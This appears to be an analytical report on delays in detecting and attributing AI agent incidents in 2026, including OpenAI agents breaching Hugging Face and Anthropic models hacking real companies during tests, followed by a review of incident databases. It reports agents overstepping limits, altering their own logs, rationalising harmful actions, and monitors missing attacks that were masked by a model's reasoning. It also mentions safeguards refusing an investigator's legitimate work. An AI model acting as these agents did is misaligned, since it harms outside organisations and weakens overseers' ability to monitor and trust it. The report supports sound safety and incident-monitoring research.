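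The date of detection is less clear. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, places it "earlier this week", which suggests Monday the 13th. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests Saturday the 11th. Both could be true if a warning appeared on Saturday and someone confirmed it on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which hints that nobody responded promptly to a weekend warning.

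Even with the later date, the detection delay was little more than two days, compared with a median dwell time of 14 days in Mandiant's cases for 2025. But these agents went from running their first command on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours, so even quick detection could come too late to prevent most of the damage.

Hugging Face also used AI to detect the intrusion. A language model sorted its security signals, and the combination of several signals exposed the attack. The company then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Its first attempt failed because commercial models refused to process the attackers' commands. The models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model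 that it could run on its own computers.

### How the two investigations met

By 16 July, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

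OpenAI's own alarm went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and its responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. There was still no sign that Hugging Face was involved.

On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The two companies could make the link by comparing these details, without having to explain the agents' behaviour.

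The intrusion was attributed to OpenAI seven to nine days after Hugging Face detected it, but only one day after OpenAI's alarm. If that alarm had gone off a week earlier, the two companies could probably have compared their evidence before Hugging Face went public. Finding all the models involved took longer. OpenAI had apparently shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, but found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

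OpenAI published its explanation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August, 37 days after the link. Its staff had used AI to review millions of past training and test runs. No model had ever solved 198 of the hacking test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concluded that impossible tasks, training that rewarded persistence, and messages from other agents had together led to the attack. The models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs, but none of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs its monitors read.

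OpenAI also ran new tests with the instructions and software that its customers' version of the model uses. With these in place, the agents' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This supports the idea that the missing safeguards were a cause, although OpenAI did not say how many runs the figure was based on.

### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

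OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests, starting on 23 July. By the next day, staff had found three incidents in six of those runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

In each test, the model had to find a secret hidden in a fictional company's computers. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet.

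- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, and took data from it. This happened in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, a public registry of software for the Python programming language.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target, searched for alternatives and broke into a real company's application.

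The earliest of these incidents dates from April, so nobody at Anthropic noticed it for 85 to 114 days. Anthropic sent notices to the three affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

PyPI's automatic security systems detected the malicious package and removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms checking new packages. A registry can remove a malicious package without finding out who made it, and Anthropic does not mention anyone tracing this one to Claude before the company's own review.

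The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so someone watching live could have stepped in. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the internet connection beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner. Its engineers took about a day to find incidents that had been in the records for up to three or four months, which suggests that difficulty recognising the incidents was not why they went unnoticed.

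However, the fast review missed one incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to identify transcripts from tests with possible internet access, and the agent overlooked a whole set. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, according to Anthropic's longer assessment of 9 September. The transcripts included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The break-in had gone unnoticed for six to eight months.

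In that run, the model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit the task eight times, but the command didn't work, and it then got into someone else's machine. A person reading the transcript could have seen from any of those attempts that the test had gone wrong.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known cases again is a reasonable but weak check of the search, because its designers already knew what those cases looked like.

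### A false murder tip and a test in Britain

The Philadelphia police run a website where the public can send information about unsolved murders. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, filled in the site's form as if it might know something about a case. The police didn't know about the submission until Anthropic told them. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

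CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the department on 7 October, which was 81 days after the tip. Those 81 days include both the time to detect the incident and the time to disclose it. The spam filter prevented any damage, so the case is closer to a near miss than to the break-ins. The case also shows why a recipient may never detect such an incident. A false tip from an AI system looks much like one from a person, and the police had no reason to investigate either kind.

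The tip was one of a group of milder cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. In some, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and in others it worked around a restriction to reach data behind a paywall or access token. The visa applications that Anthropic reported to the State Department on 8 October took longer to come to light, and the first took at least 130 days.

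In July, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainers. The institute says no harm resulted. In this test the model's internet access was deliberate, and the institute reported the incident on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The report came at most 34 days after the incident.

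### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July Anthropic judged its first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' values, a harness being the software that runs a model during a test. According to Anthropic, Claude attacked real companies because its instructions said it had no internet access, so it assumed everything it found was part of a simulation. The evidence was largely Claude's written reasoning, in which it repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

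Anthropic revised this account 41 days later. It now said the models had shown biased reasoning, by reading the evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, by pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It conceded that it should not have relied on what Claude had written to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

The change came mainly from reruns, in which engineers cut a transcript off at a chosen action, edited the text before that point, and let the model continue many times. An AI grader then judged whether the model took the action.

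| Model and moment | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, planning to publish the package | None | Goes ahead in about 45% of reruns |
| | Stronger signs that the internet is real | Still about 45% |
| | A plain statement that the host is live on the public internet | 0% by the original route; 22% look for a simulated route |
| Research model, where it had stopped its attack | None | Stops in 5.5% |
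| | Real company's name replaced with an invented one | Stops in 0% |
| | Reasoning starts with a statement that the target is real | Stops in 100% |
| Opus 4.7, at the real company's website | None | Acts against it in about 69% |
| | A record showing an established business | About 67% |
| | A notice that access is not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| | An operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

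In reruns, Mythos 5 attacked just as often when there were signs that the internet was real, even though the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. This suggests that mistaking the internet for a simulation was not the only reason it attacked. For Opus 4.7, permission made a large difference and realism made almost none. The two models therefore needed different explanations, although the July account had attributed both incidents mainly to the same mistake about internet access.

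In July Anthropic drew some optimism from the fact that its newest model, a research model, had stopped by itself once it recognised that the target was real. In the reruns, however, the model stopped within ten actions only about one time in 18, so the original run may have been lucky.

Anthropic also tested whether the models could recognise the evidence. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the original run without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The research model showed a smaller gap, with 66% for separate copies and 31% for the original.

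The research model's answers to direct questions were a poor guide to what it did. When asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that the target was real, it answered no 225 times out of 300. In 210 of those 225 cases it continued with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar result when it replayed the scenario from its own incident. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack, even though the model often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

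Anthropic also built a simulated version of the hacking test. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates may be too high, because the software that ran the simulation was meant to provoke bad behaviour. The results are also hard to interpret because any model that described the situation as a simulation was correct.

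The reruns don't show that the people who set up the tests were blameless. Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet, so the misconfiguration was a necessary cause, as were the models' choices. As of September, the company had not found a single cause in training for the biased reasoning.

Anthropic found the incidents in its own transcripts, so it knew immediately whose models were responsible. It had identified the misconfiguration by 30 July, six days after finding the incidents, but it took 47 days to publish an account of the models' behaviour that it had tested with reruns. At Hugging Face, the hard part was identifying the owner, which two companies did in a day once each had information to compare.

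### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. That week includes most of the attack but none of the four occasions when OpenAI's staff noticed something. The public relies mainly on OpenAI's own account for the events that matter most in explaining the delay: the sighting in May, the decision to let the test run in June, and the response to the crash.

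Anthropic gave METR broader terms, which let it read transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents and talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The first agreement ran for eight weeks, and both sides have to agree to any extension. Preparing the transcripts for METR led Anthropic's staff to find the January incident before METR had published anything.

Other outsiders get much less information. Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript in its September assessment, but it had withheld the others in July to protect the affected organisations. Its October report names no organisations and gives fewer details about each case than it otherwise would, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a fair reason, but the omissions prevent outsiders from repeating most of the reruns or checking the dates.

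### What held up each case

| Incident | Onset | Someone noticed | Detection delay, days | Affected party learned whose agent it was | Days from onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal service | 12 May | About 26 May | About 14 | By 27 June | 46 |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 11 to 13 July | 0 to 2 | 20 July | 9 |
| Anthropic, earliest incident found in July | April | 24 July | 85 to 114 | 27 July at the earliest | 88 or more |
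| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | August | 182 to 242 | By 9 September | At most 251 |
| First visa application | May | By 8 October | At most 160 | 8 October | 130 to 160 |
| British test | July | By 4 August | At most 34 | Unclear | Unclear |
| False murder tip | 18 July | By 7 October | At most 81 | 7 October | 81 |

Anthropic's long delays happened mostly because nobody was reviewing the existing transcripts. A review took about a day, but the company started it only after a competitor's public embarrassment. The January incident stayed hidden for a few weeks longer because the review was hasty. The volume of text also mattered, because no team of people could read 481 million transcripts, though the technology that produced them also made them searchable.

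People at OpenAI had warnings and misjudged them, as security teams in many industries do. OpenAI's remedies, such as clearer responsibility and faster escalation, are conventional. But agents leaving notes for one another was new, and a responder who had never seen this lead to a break-in had less reason to stop a test. The delay caused by this unfamiliarity should shrink now that every large AI company knows about the incident.

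Hugging Face went about a week without identifying a culprit because the evidence was split between two companies, which can also happen with human attackers. OpenAI had the transcripts but did not yet know there was anything to look for.

Better monitoring would not have removed every delay, however. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI model that reads another model's records after a run, on the old transcripts. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When engineers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and left the actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50%. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet was simulated, so the monitor treated the attack as permitted. Such commentary, which ordinary programs don't produce, can delay detection even when an AI system isn't trying to hide anything.

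The same monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack. It would also have caught the research model, but probably only because that model eventually wrote that it had done harm. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Engineers built them after the first three incidents became known, so a different kind of incident would be a harder test.

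The false tip fits the institutional explanation best. Only Anthropic had a record connecting the tip to Claude, and the police depended on the company to find it and tell them. The public dates for the British test are too vague to show what, if anything, caused a delay.

### Why these delays are not typical

The companies found most of these cases by searching for them, so the delays depended largely on when they searched. Anthropic found its April incident on 24 July because OpenAI had gone public on 21 July. If OpenAI had gone public a month earlier, Anthropic's delay would probably have been about a month shorter, with the same models and monitoring. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

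The published cases probably also leave out attempts that a monitor blocked immediately, and harm in systems whose owners kept no transcripts. An average of the table's figures would therefore be a poor estimate of how long agent incidents generally take to detect and trace.

Hacking tests also differ from ordinary use because the model is instructed to break into something and has fewer safeguards to stop it. Anthropic thinks Claude is unlikely to behave as it did in the four break-ins when customers use it for other work. But a laboratory running its own tests has complete transcripts and staff who know how to read them. A hospital or ambulance service that buys an agent usually lacks both, so incidents there may take longer to find, even if they are rarer and milder.

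## What incident databases can and cannot show about delay

Public incident databases hold thousands of entries and cover a far wider range of AI systems than the dated agent incidents of 2026, which come mostly from a few laboratories that searched their own files. But the dates in these databases mostly show when something happened and when the press wrote about it. The databases rarely record when someone noticed the problem or traced it to an AI system, so they are hard to use for estimating the average delay in detection or attribution.

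### How the databases find and date events

Anyone can submit a news article or other public report to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. The database had 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by its founder. Several reports can describe one incident, and the database held 1,597 incidents on 27 July. Contributors found many of the earliest entries by opening promising links from the first three pages of Google results, according to the database's history. That method favoured events that people were still writing about years later.

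The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a monitor that uses a news service to process more than 150,000 articles a day and group those about the same event. An AI system then sorts the events by country, sector, severity and type of harm. In early December 2026 the OECD listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, twelve times as many entries as the AI Incident Database had in July. The method changed in November 2024, so a trend that crosses that date may partly reflect the new method.

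Two other collections add little information about time. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also accepts public submissions. It defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", which excludes incidents that nobody has discovered. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by cause and by 24 types of risk. Its "timing" category records only whether a risk arose before or after a system's release.

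An entry's date can be later than the events it concerns. The OECD's monitor has an entry dated 2 December 2026 for a lawsuit in which Icecat, a Dutch data company, accuses OpenAI of training ChatGPT on its product database without permission. Any such training happened earlier, so a delay measured from the entry's date would leave out the time between the training and the lawsuit.

In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added two much older cases on the same day. In one, a police lieutenant in Kansas had allegedly used licence-plate cameras to follow his estranged wife. Local television had reported his arrest in October 2022, nearly four years before the entry appeared. In the other, a student had stabbed three small boys in Zürich on 1 October 2024. The public knew about the attack at once, but it was publicly recognised as an AI incident only after the charge sheet revealed that he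 had used ChatGPT to plan it. The entry appeared 715 days after the attack, and prosecutors may have known about the chatbot for much of that time.

### What the time from event to report contains

Suppose a newspaper reports the invented hospital chatbot case on 13 May, the day after the hospital tells its patients. The AI Incident Database would date the incident to the first harm, on 10 March, so the reporting lag, from the incident date to the news report, would be 64 days.

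| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| First harm until the pharmacist notices | 14 |
| Detection until the firm finds the missing line | 35 |
| Discovery of the cause until disclosure | 14 |
| Disclosure until the newspaper article | 1 |

Detection accounts for less than a quarter of the 64-day lag, which excludes the week between the fault and the first harm. A researcher who has only the lag's start and end dates can't separate the stages, so the lag gives only an upper limit on how long detection took after the first harm.

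Calculating the delays requires fields that the database mostly lacks. The European Commission's template for serious incident reports has more of these fields, as Sidhu and colleagues describe.

| What the calculation needs | AI Incident Database | Commission's template |
|---|---|---|
| Date of onset | No field | A start date, without a definition |
| Date of detection | No field | Yes |
| Date of attribution | No field | None, apart from the date of the final report |
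| Version of the system | Name of the product or model | Software and firmware versions |
| Certainty about the cause | "Known" or "potential", for some entries | "Likely" at first, definitive in the final report |

Atherton and McGregor let editors add a note when there is a meaningful gap between an incident and its entry. The notes are optional free text, so they can help explain a single case but can't be used to calculate an average delay.

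### How long incidents take to reach the press

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the reporting lag in the AI Incident Database for 75 incidents involving self-driving cars and 296 involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos).

| | Self-driving cars, 2014 to 2025 | Deepfakes since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lag | 170 days | 17 days |
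| Median lag | About 17 days | 1 day |

The median lag for cars comes from a log-normal curve that the researchers fitted to the lags. This kind of curve suits quantities that are usually small and occasionally very large. Its centre is 2.84 on a natural-log scale, so the median is e^2.84, or about 17. The mean is ten times as large because a few reports came very late. If each article counts separately, coverage of a trial years after a crash would also raise the mean.

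Both figures are weak evidence of how long detection takes. The people in a car crash know about it immediately, so most of the lag must be the time before a journalist reported it. A deepfake usually does its damage by attracting attention, and a fake that fools everyone never enters the database. No comparable figure exists for hidden faults such as a biased ranking program or a chatbot that gives wrong doses.

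The researchers also left out lags that were negative or longer than five years. These records typically made up 8% to 13% of the total. A negative lag is presumably a dating error, but a lag of six years may be real, and leaving it out shortens the average lag.

Before 2019, deepfake incidents often took several years to reach the database. The median delay has since fallen to one day. Some of that fall is probably real, but the researchers could not yet have counted any 2025 incident that will take several years to surface.

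### Why a young database makes detection look fast

Suppose 20 AI incidents happen every month, of which ten surface after 1 month and ten after 18. The true average delay is 9.5 months. A database that covers only incidents from the past 12 months contains none of the slow ones, so the average delay in its records is 1 month. If data collection continues, the slow incidents begin to appear and the average rises, even though detection has not become slower.

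| Period covered | Quick incidents recorded | Slow incidents recorded | Average delay, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 110 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 24 months | 230 | 60 | 4.5 |
| 36 months | 350 | 180 | 6.8 |
| 60 months | 590 | 420 | 8.1 |
| 120 months | 1,190 | 1,020 | 8.8 |

Sorting the same entries by the year of the incident shows the opposite trend. After 36 months, the average delay is 9.5 months for incidents from the first year, 6.7 for the second and 1.0 for the third. Detection seems to have become almost ten times as fast, although its actual speed has again not changed.

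Grouping incidents by the date of discovery, roughly as Mandiant does with breaches, gives the correct average delay if the number of incidents is steady. If ten incidents that take one month to discover and ten that take 18 months occur every month, then each month brings ten discoveries of each kind, and their average delay is 9.5 months. But if incidents double every year, the slow ones discovered today date from a time when there were far fewer incidents. Quick discoveries then outnumber slow ones by 2.7 to 1, and the average drops to 5.6 months.

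AI is a young, fast-growing field, so both biases make its incidents look quicker to detect than they are. A comparison with an older, slower-growing technology could therefore favour AI even if AI incidents took longer to detect.

### How epidemiologists correct for missing cases

Epidemiologists call this problem right truncation, because cases with delays beyond a certain length are missing from the data. It affected early estimates of how long HIV takes to cause AIDS. In the mid-1980s, doctors knew the exact date of some infections because the patients had caught the virus from a blood transfusion. But the records included only people who had already fallen ill, and most of the transfusions were recent, so the incubation period appeared to be a few years. It later turned out to be about ten years for untreated patients.

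The correction starts with the oldest cases. In the example, an analyst in month 24 can use the 120 incidents from the first six months, because all of them have surfaced. Of these, 60 surfaced quickly and 60 slowly, which gives the true average delay of 9.5 months. For recent months, the analyst knows that only half the incidents have surfaced, so they count each recorded incident twice.

This second step is called nowcasting. Abraham and colleagues found that 97.7% of the recorded deepfake incidents since 2021 had reached the database within four months, so they adjusted only the latest four months. If a fifth of a month's incidents would normally have been recorded so far, they counted each recorded incident as five, the largest correction they allowed.

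The method can't find a delay longer than the database's history. In month 12 of the example, no incident is old enough to have surfaced after 18 months, so the corrected average is still 1 month. The method also misses incidents that never surface. It assumes that delays stay the same over time, but a new monitoring tool or reporting law may change them. McGregor concluded in a talk that nowcasting AI incidents was possible "but also super hard".

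Estimates of attribution delay are easier to correct, provided somebody keeps a list of unexplained incidents. If a hospital notices ten strange overdoses, explains five after 10 days and still can't explain the other five after 100, the average delay is 10 days for the explained cases but at least 55 days for all ten. Public AI incident databases can't supply such a list, because an overdose that nobody has connected with AI doesn't qualify for an entry.

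### Incidents without a clear beginning, number or cause

Some entries would have no meaningful delay however long researchers waited. Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database and two schemes for classifying them. The CSET scheme, which covered 214 of the incidents, sorts them by the harm they did. The other records a system's goals, its methods and the technical reasons it failed. The researchers identified four patterns that are hard to record.

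- Some incidents have no clear start or end. A disinformation campaign that uses AI can run for years, change its methods and cross borders, while the press describes it as one continuing story.
- Some failures repeat. One entry covers an official investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, and the reports don't always give enough detail to separate the crashes.
- Some harm is diffuse, so there may be no first victim whose injury could supply a date.
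- Some facts are unavailable or permanently lost. A company may know things that it hasn't published, but it may also have kept poor logs, or someone may have destroyed them.

The cause can also stay uncertain, and Paeth and colleagues expect such gaps to remain even if reporting becomes mandatory.

The scheme for classifying the technical causes of incidents records uncertainty by labeling each cause "known" or "potential". Annotators support each label with a quoted passage and an explanation, and other experts can later change the label. If the database also kept the date of each change, the day a cause moved from "potential" to "known" would be a usable date of attribution.

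### What news coverage leaves out

News-based databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Diffuse harms are probably among the slowest to detect, so having too few of them lowers the average recorded delay, even in an old database.

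One entry in an incident database can represent anything from a single death to thousands of conversations. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, each representing one case. For 2025 they found 12 entries, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because some entries summarised harm to many people. An average delay per entry would give one person's death the same weight as an entry that covers thousands of conversations.

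California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision, so those reports can be used to check how completely the database records incidents. Abraham and colleagues compared them with the monthly number of incidents in the database and found a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. Shifting the database's figures by up to six months in either direction never raised the correlation above 0.20, so late reporting can't explain most of the mismatch. After the company Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, while news coverage pushed the database's count up.

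Incident databases also cover financial markets only partly. The AI Incident Database gives a trading algorithm that causes a "flash crash" as an example of an incident. Traders notice such a crash within minutes, but attribution can take much longer. American regulators published their explanation of the flash crash of 6 May 2010 after 147 days, and prosecutors charged a British trader with contributing to it almost five years after the event. Smaller losses are less likely to enter a database. If a trading program misreads the news and sells a share too cheaply, outsiders see an ordinary price movement, and the firm has no reason to publicise its mistake.

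Companies could fill many of these gaps. Many keep customer complaints and bug reports, which should show when somebody first noticed a problem. But *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that AI developers and users reported too few of them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), the database's founder writes that companies have not shared incident records as he had hoped, because a written account of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit.

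### What listed companies told their investors

Stock-market filings might have provided a second set of dates, since US law requires listed companies to publish regular reports and announce some events as they happen. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested how often AI incidents appear in these filings. They started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and could match 307 to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident.

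| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit or official proceeding | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The filings mainly mentioned incidents that had cost a lot of money or led to formal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language, which fitted both the technology and the harm in just 84 cases.

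The companies mostly did not report the incidents at all, rather than reporting them late. About three of the seven incidents in the first two rows had appeared within six months, and extending the search to 24 months added no incidents to the seven. The search seems to have been thorough, since the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 of the other incidents and found nothing they had missed.

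The companies didn't necessarily break the law, which generally requires them to disclose only what matters to investors. They may also have discussed incidents in press releases or on their websites, which Chincholikar and Chawla didn't search. The sample is also narrow, since Alphabet and Meta account for 167 of the 307 incidents.

In 398 of the 1,389 entries (29%), the database listed only individuals or generic groups and no identifiable firm. Among the incidents that were matched to a company, a second researcher checked 80 and chose a different company in 14. All 14 entries listed more than one company, so attribution depended partly on who read the entry.

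### What a usable record would hold

A better record would give each stage its own date and state how certain that date is. For the hospital chatbot, an entry written on 13 May could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 3 March | Known, from the firm's change history |
| First harm | 10 March | Estimated, from the patient's file |
| Detection | 24 March, by a hospital pharmacist | Known |
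| AI involvement established | 27 March | Known |
| System identified | 2 April, with the versions of the model and instructions | Known |
| Cause established | 28 April, a missing line | Known, after reruns with and without it |
| Party answerable | Still open | Unknown |

A researcher could use this entry to calculate the detection delay from either onset or first harm, and compare it with the same interval for another technology. The open question at the bottom shows that this part of attribution has taken at least 50 days. The version would help a researcher see whether several incidents had the same cause. The pharmacist's role would help distinguish between explanations for delay, because if customers and patients find most of the faults in a collection, that suggests the companies' monitoring is weak.

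After a competent investigation, companies already have most of these facts on file. Authorities will receive some of them under Europe's reporting rules, but the AI Act doesn't require those authorities to combine or publish the reports, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. The OECD plans to add public submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. Court rulings often arrive years after the harm, so adding them may raise the average delay in the monitor's data even if companies are finding their faults sooner.
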